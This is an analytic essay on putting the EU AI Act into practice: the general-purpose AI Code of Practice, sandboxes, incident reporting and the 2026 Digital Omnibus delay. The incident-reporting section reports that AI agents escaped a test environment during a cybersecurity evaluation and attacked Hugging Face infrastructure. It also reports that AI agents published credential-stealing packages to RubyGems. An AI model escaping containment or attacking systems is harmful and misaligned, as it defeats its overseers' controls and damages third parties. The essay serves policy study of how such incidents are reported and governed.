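Companies can't follow an instruction to manage "systemic risk" until someone explains what that involves. For high-risk systems, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, which are technical specifications for meeting the law's requirements. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, regulators presume that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The standards are late, and EU legislators gave this as a reason when they postponed the high-risk duties in 2026.

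Standards for general-purpose models would have taken too long as well, so the Act provided for a quicker Code of Practice. The European Parliament's research service describes the code as non-binding guidance on how providers can technically meet their obligations (EPRS, 2025). A company can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means.

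The AI Office organised the work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and 13 independent experts led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and governments attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and took comments on each. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that hundreds of participants had given feedback over three rounds. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

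In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a study for the European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) trace how the most disputed passages changed between drafts. The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second separated these from "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights, and critics objected that companies could now treat considering large-scale discrimination as optional. The third draft further weakened the wording on these additional risks and made significant concessions to providers on copyright. The final version dropped the two-tier list and requires signatories to analyse whether other risks are also systemic. It also dropped protection for whistleblowers, but kept external assessments of the riskiest models.

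These revisions responded to arguments. Participants could point out that a clause was unclear or a test too expensive, but they had no results to discuss because nobody had yet applied the Code. In Sabel and Zeitlin's terms, the process produced a provisional goal with unusually wide participation, but the rest of the cycle was still to come.

OpenAI and Mistral were among the early signatories of the Code. Torchio and Goodger reported that by September 2025 most Western providers had signed or publicly supported it, and that only one of the largest companies, Meta, had refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

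The arrangements for updating the Code are loose. Article 56 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a review "as appropriate", especially when standards emerge. The amended article also requires the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its objectives. Torchio and Goodger expect the next review by 2027 at the latest. Prović thinks the Code needs a formal mechanism with a regular, predictable timetable to keep it from becoming obsolete. A timetable would help, but an experimentalist review would also have to compare how different companies carried out the same commitment, and Article 56 does not require companies to answer one another's questions.

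### The Commission's fallback powers

The Commission can write the rules itself if either route fails. Under Article 56(9), it may adopt common rules for general-purpose models if the AI Office judges a code inadequate, and it could also have done so if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025. Under Article 41, it may adopt "common specifications" in place of missing standards, but it must first have requested a standard. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable period, and one further ground for acting is that the standards delivered do not comply with the request. According to the Commission's *Article 41* page, systems that follow these specifications are presumed to comply, and providers who depart from them must justify their alternative.

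The 2026 amendment left both powers intact but removed a separate power to formally approve a code. The European Union considered that power unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect.

The Commission's power to replace the Code with its own rules counts as a penalty default only if those rules would have been unworkable, which was true for the early months at most. In September 2024 the AI Office was less than a year old and had no draft to impose. By March 2025 it had three drafts, and the Commission could have turned the latest into tolerable, binding rules. Companies that negotiated with this in mind were responding to an ordinary shadow of hierarchy, the threat that an authority will impose its own rules, rather than to a penalty default.

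The position of a company that refuses to sign the Code is a better candidate for a penalty default. The Act's open duties still apply to the company, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate, without knowing in advance what will be enough. It can expect more requests for information, and it still risks a fine. This default leaves the company to decide what to do but forces it to disclose what it is doing. However, Meta preferred this position to signing the Code, so the default was evidently not unwelcome enough to make every company sign.

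For high-risk systems, the fallback has so far failed to produce standards on time. When the standards were late, the Commission had no common specifications ready either, and the legislators moved the deadlines to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that wanted to put off compliance therefore gained from the delay, the opposite of what a penalty default should do. The threat of common specifications may become more credible. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) observes in *Common Specifications* that the Commission seems increasingly inclined to use them, as ten sectoral laws already allow. But if the Commission can write good specifications, this too becomes a case of hierarchy.

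### Companies that help write their own rules

AI developers know the most about how their models work and fail. Regulators need this knowledge, but relying on developers for it may lead them to adopt the rules the industry wants, a problem known as regulatory capture. Experimentalist governance is particularly vulnerable to capture because the people who apply a rule also help to revise it. Dynamic accountability is meant to limit this risk, but it needs reviewers who know nearly as much as the developers.

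Some evidence suggests that the industry had an advantage in drafting the Code. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, which found that companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to dedicated workshops. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became much less open from around the third draft. The American government was also lobbying over the Code. In the same months, the text lost its whistleblower protection. Providers of the riskiest models do not have to give regulators full reports until they release a model, and Torchio and Goodger fear that may be too late for regulators to act on them.

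This pattern is worrying, but it does not prove that the companies' privileged access led to the concessions. The experts may have learned in the workshops which measures were impractical. Some late changes also went against the companies' interests. For example, the final draft dropped the two-tier list that critics had attacked as a favour to business. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence against capture, since a company can dislike a text even after its industry has softened it.

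European start-ups, like the large American companies, can influence the rules. Sabbaghian and Singh examined European start-ups, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and found that they could do so through consultations and negotiations. They also warn that access is unequal and that well-resourced firms may use participation to align standards with their own business. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding requirements for the models underlying systems such as ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Code of Practice apparently grew out of that proposal.

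Prović defends the process by comparing it with the usual alternative, traditional standards bodies. She argues that these bodies allow only limited public input and charge fees that can exclude smaller participants, whereas the Code's independent experts mediated among a large and varied group. She cites surveys in which 82% of American voters said technology executives cannot regulate themselves and 63% thought government regulators lack an adequate understanding of new technologies. Prović works at the AI Office, which ran the process, and acknowledges that participation can become a mere show. Torchio and Goodger, who are independent of the Office and more critical, still judge that the Commission mostly managed an inclusive process skilfully.

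The comparison with standards bodies is fair, but it concerns who may take part. A campaign group that takes part still can't check a developer's claim that a test is impossible or a safeguard is sufficient. The Code's external assessments could help, because they give outside evaluators access to a company's most capable model versions. However, a company can avoid them if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Torchio and Goodger also want the AI Office to hire many more technical experts, and point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees when they wrote.

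## Reporting, comparison and revision at the speed of AI

Hiring more experts would help the AI Office only if it also receives evidence of how the rules work. The AI Act's two main sources of such evidence are regulatory sandboxes, where authorities watch companies test new systems, and reports of serious failures. For the experimentalist cycle to work, someone must compare this evidence, and someone with the power to change the rules must act on it.

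### What a sandbox produces

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with a regulator. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016. Every EU country must set up at least one for AI, alone or with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, postponed it by a year.

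Few countries would have been ready. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and sixteen had not communicated any plans. The count leaves one country unaccounted for. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority used this experience to publish guidelines for other companies, a small example of a regulator turning individual tests into general advice.

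When a test ends, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company may use the report as evidence that it complies with the Act, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 57.7*. Other regulators may never see it, because the Commission and the AI Board need the company's agreement to read it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. This is the first obstacle to comparing results across authorities. A company has good reason to withhold a report on a failed test, which is often what other authorities most need to read.

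National authorities must also send annual reports to the AI Office and the Board and publish at least a summary, as Blue Note Logic notes in its list of the Act's obligations. The first report is due a year after a sandbox opens. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, the authority's first report will not be due until August 2028, eight months after the main high-risk duties begin.

Authorities have a forum for comparing results but little obligation to do so. They coordinate through the AI Board, which has a sub-group on sandboxes, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The amended Act allows them to exchange best practices but does not require an authority to explain to the others why its results differ from theirs.

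The count that Marcelin cites comes from Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies three problems:

- **Capacity.** Sandboxes need a lot of staff time and directly help only the few companies admitted to them.
- **Coordination.** Authorities may interpret the same requirement differently, and companies could then choose the most lenient sandbox.
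- **Attractiveness to firms.** Participation is voluntary, and companies may worry about confidentiality. A successful test also doesn't create a presumption that the system complies with the Act, whereas following a harmonised standard does.

Ahern wants the EU to coordinate the national sandboxes more firmly so that companies receive consistent answers. Sabel and Zeitlin's theory suggests comparing the authorities instead, so that the differences between them become useful. Firmer coordination would make this comparison easier if it required every authority to record its tests in the same way, but requiring them all to give the same answer would remove the differences to be compared.

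The sandboxes are also limited in what they can test. Genicot and Moraes (2025), in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*, distinguish sandboxes that relax the rules from those that mainly offer legal guidance. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications companies try out mobile money under relaxed rules, learned what happened without the usual restrictions, and five years later issued general guidelines on electronic money. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and need no licence, so a sandbox has no prior approval to waive. Genicot and Moraes conclude that AI sandboxes focus on guidance, while a separate procedure for testing in real-world conditions aims to remove legal barriers. A sandbox focused on guidance can show that a requirement is unclear or expensive, but it provides little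 evidence about whether a different requirement would work better.

### From one test to a general rule

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) try to explain how a single test could eventually change the law. They use "Coleman's bathtub", the sociologist James Coleman's diagram of how society-wide rules affect individuals, whose combined responses then change society. In their version, the Commission is at the top and companies are at the bottom. National authorities, the AI Office and standards bodies sit between them, translating rules on the way down and gathering evidence on the way up.

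Suppose a small company is developing recruitment software. The Act requires human oversight and safeguards against bias, but no standard yet specifies how much is enough. In a sandbox, the company proposes a way of testing its software and the authority responds. They revise the software and the test until they provisionally agree on what the law requires, and they record that agreement in the exit report. One such agreement is weak evidence, but if authorities collect many exit reports and find that similar companies settled on similar tests, they can put those tests into guidance or a standard. If the companies all struggled with the same requirement, the Commission has a reason to propose changing it.

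This works only if the reports are comparable. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore examine software such as the Sandbox Configurator, a proposed tool that would record legal requirements and test objectives in machine-readable form. Authorities could then trace how an interpretation changed and where participants disagreed. The account is plausible, but it describes an idealised process and offers no results from a working sandbox. It also depends on exit reports circulating, which companies can prevent.

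### Incidents that regulators may not hear about

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, or to the AI Office if it supervises the system. The Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The Omnibus postponed both the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties themselves, so there will presumably be few such reports before December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the AI Office.

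The limits of this separate duty became clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The models compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* shows that OpenAI's duty to do so was uncertain.

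Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face case, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither is binding.

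Another difficulty is that the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was primarily responsible for the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released during the incident, also took part. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural trigger for the reporting duty. If a future incident involves only internal models, a company could argue that it has nothing to report. It is also unclear whether the duty covers near misses.

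Other cases suggest that these gaps matter. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this, but cannot establish OpenAI's reasons. The company first decides whether an event counts as reportable, and the AI Office can't compare incidents it doesn't know about.

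LawAI recommends clearer guidelines and protection from sanctions for companies that report incidents, as in aviation. It also wants companies to report near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. In separate proposals for California, it argues that a state agency should be able to add new types of reportable incident without waiting for legislation. It criticises California's law for not letting officials share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure. Sharing reports would bring incident reporting closer to peer review, because competitors may recognise a fault that a regulator would miss.

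### Who can change which rule

The Commission can issue guidelines quickly, as it did for cybersecurity breaches, but they only explain how it interprets the law. It can make binding changes to some parts of the Act through delegated acts. These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission can use delegated acts to add a high-risk use if it falls within one of the Act's eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It can also use them to change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Banning a practice, adding a new high-risk area or rewriting the definition of a serious incident requires full legislation.

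Article 112 is meant to tie the use of these powers to evidence. Every year the Commission must assess whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. A broader evaluation is due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page. Both reviews are more frequent than the water directive's six-year cycle, but they can use only the evidence available at the time.

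The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May 2026. Most of the governments consulted saw no need for changes, and they generally considered it too early to judge. The Commission also received 547 responses to a public consultation and examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. The database relies mainly on media coverage from around the world, and many of its summaries were too short for the Commission to tell which part of the AI Act applied. There were no national results for the review to compare.

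The Commission did identify one gap in the Act's existing bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For many other problems, including chatbots that offer emotional support, it decided to wait for more evidence, some of which it expects to come from sandboxes.

In one case this reasoning was circular. Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it had no empirical evidence that classifying these systems as high-risk would fail to protect people. But the high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody could have gathered such evidence. If authorities need experience with a rule to improve it, postponing the rule also delays any improvements.

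### Was the Digital Omnibus a lesson from experience?

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

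The legislators wrote that experience with the parts of the Act already in force could inform the rest. The delay rests on narrower experience. Technical standards and many national authorities were late, which made compliance more costly than expected. This showed how long it takes to prepare for the law. However, no company had yet worked under the high-risk duties, so the legislators could not have learned whether those duties protected anyone.

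Other parts of the Omnibus are better examples of learning from implementation. Since February 2025, the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support staff knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The legislators cited experience from companies and other interested parties, and evidence of the burden on smaller firms. These lessons concerned cost, and the legislators cited no evidence about whether the original duty had improved anyone's understanding of AI.

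The Omnibus also banned the sexual deepfake systems that the Commission had identified as a gap. The ban responded to actual harm, but the Commission's review probably did not prompt it, because the review appeared less than four weeks before Parliament's vote. The review's incident data came from the media, not from the Act's own reporting system.

One smaller change may make future learning harder. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for companies' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The Omnibus makes the template voluntary so that companies can adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. Sabel and Zeitlin favour this kind of local discretion, but they pair it with common measures, which this change lacks.

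Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser want governments to act now and revise later, so an early amendment is not a failure in their view. But the Omnibus both revises the law and delays action further, and their argument supports only the revision.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises it from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Her paper *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels has only given itself more time. This fairly describes the postponement, which left most of the duties in place, but it does not fit the new ban.

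Digital-rights groups feared the reverse. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign organisations, attacked the Commission's wider package of digital amendments as a rollback of protections. The transitional rules give this objection some force. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling that version without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the exemption for private uses has no end date. Some effects of the sixteen-month delay could therefore last much longer.

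### The timetable beside the technology

The dates below come from the Act's original timetable and the Omnibus, which amended it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the date the amendment took effect.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | 0 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
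| 2 February 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus | 55 |
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus enters into force | 63 |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on sexual deepfake systems applies | 67 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes | 75 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for listed high-risk uses | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products; first broad review due | 87 |

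The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is fast for EU legislation. Even so, it did not take account of the RubyGems incident. The incident happened in May 2026, the month before Parliament's vote, but according to LawAI it came to light only after the Hugging Face breach in July. By then Parliament and the Council had adopted the text, which left the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

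These incidents are an imperfect test of the Omnibus, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as recruitment, and the rules for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable. But cyber risks did come up in the annual review. When the Commission consulted governments in mid-2025, one suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. Existing EU law seemed sufficient to the Commission, which marked the issue for further monitoring. The Commission's incident data ended in May 2025, a year before both the review and the RubyGems incident.

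### Slow revision, uncertain rules and irreversible errors

These dates support the complaint that revision is too slow for AI, although the Commission can make some changes without new legislation. It extended incident reporting to cybersecurity breaches through guidelines, and a delegated act can take effect within months. But guidelines are non-binding, and delegated acts are limited to certain parts of the Act. Faster lawmaking would not have given the first annual review better evidence. Sharing exit reports and requiring companies to report near misses would probably help more than shortening the legislative process by a few weeks.

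Companies, by contrast, often worry that constant revision leaves them unable to plan. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite studies linking legal uncertainty to hesitant investment and uneven preparation for compliance, but argue that some uncertainty is necessary, because regulators who fix the meaning of "sufficient human oversight" too early lose the chance to learn from practice. They still regard legal certainty as the long-term aim.

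That is a good reason to leave open what a rule should require, but nobody learns anything from uncertainty about when the rule will apply. The Omnibus entered into force only six days before the original August 2026 deadline, so a company that had prepared on time had spent money that a competitor saved by waiting. Regulators could avoid much of this by announcing revision dates well in advance and giving companies a fixed period to adapt.

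Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for experimentalism. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. The usual reply is to keep the trials small. Ahern traces regulatory sandboxes to a British proposal modelled on clinical trials, in which a few patients try a drug before doctors prescribe it widely. Regulators can also learn from near misses, as aviation authorities do.

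Both replies have limits for advanced AI. The Hugging Face breach began in a test environment that OpenAI had designed to isolate its models from the internet. About 1,200 agents were involved, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. The breach did no physical damage, but it showed that a test can cause the harm it was meant to reveal. Learning from near misses depends on hearing about them, and the EU's reporting duty may not cover them. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a system from the market, but it cannot recall a model that others have copied.

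Zeitlin and Rangoni's condition of moderate interdependence rules out free experimentation where the dangers cross borders. Different authorities can reasonably try different tests for biased recruitment software, because they can correct a poor test and compensate the rejected applicants. The case for common minimum safeguards is much stronger for models that could help someone attack a power grid, and regulators would then be able to experiment only with measures that add to those safeguards.
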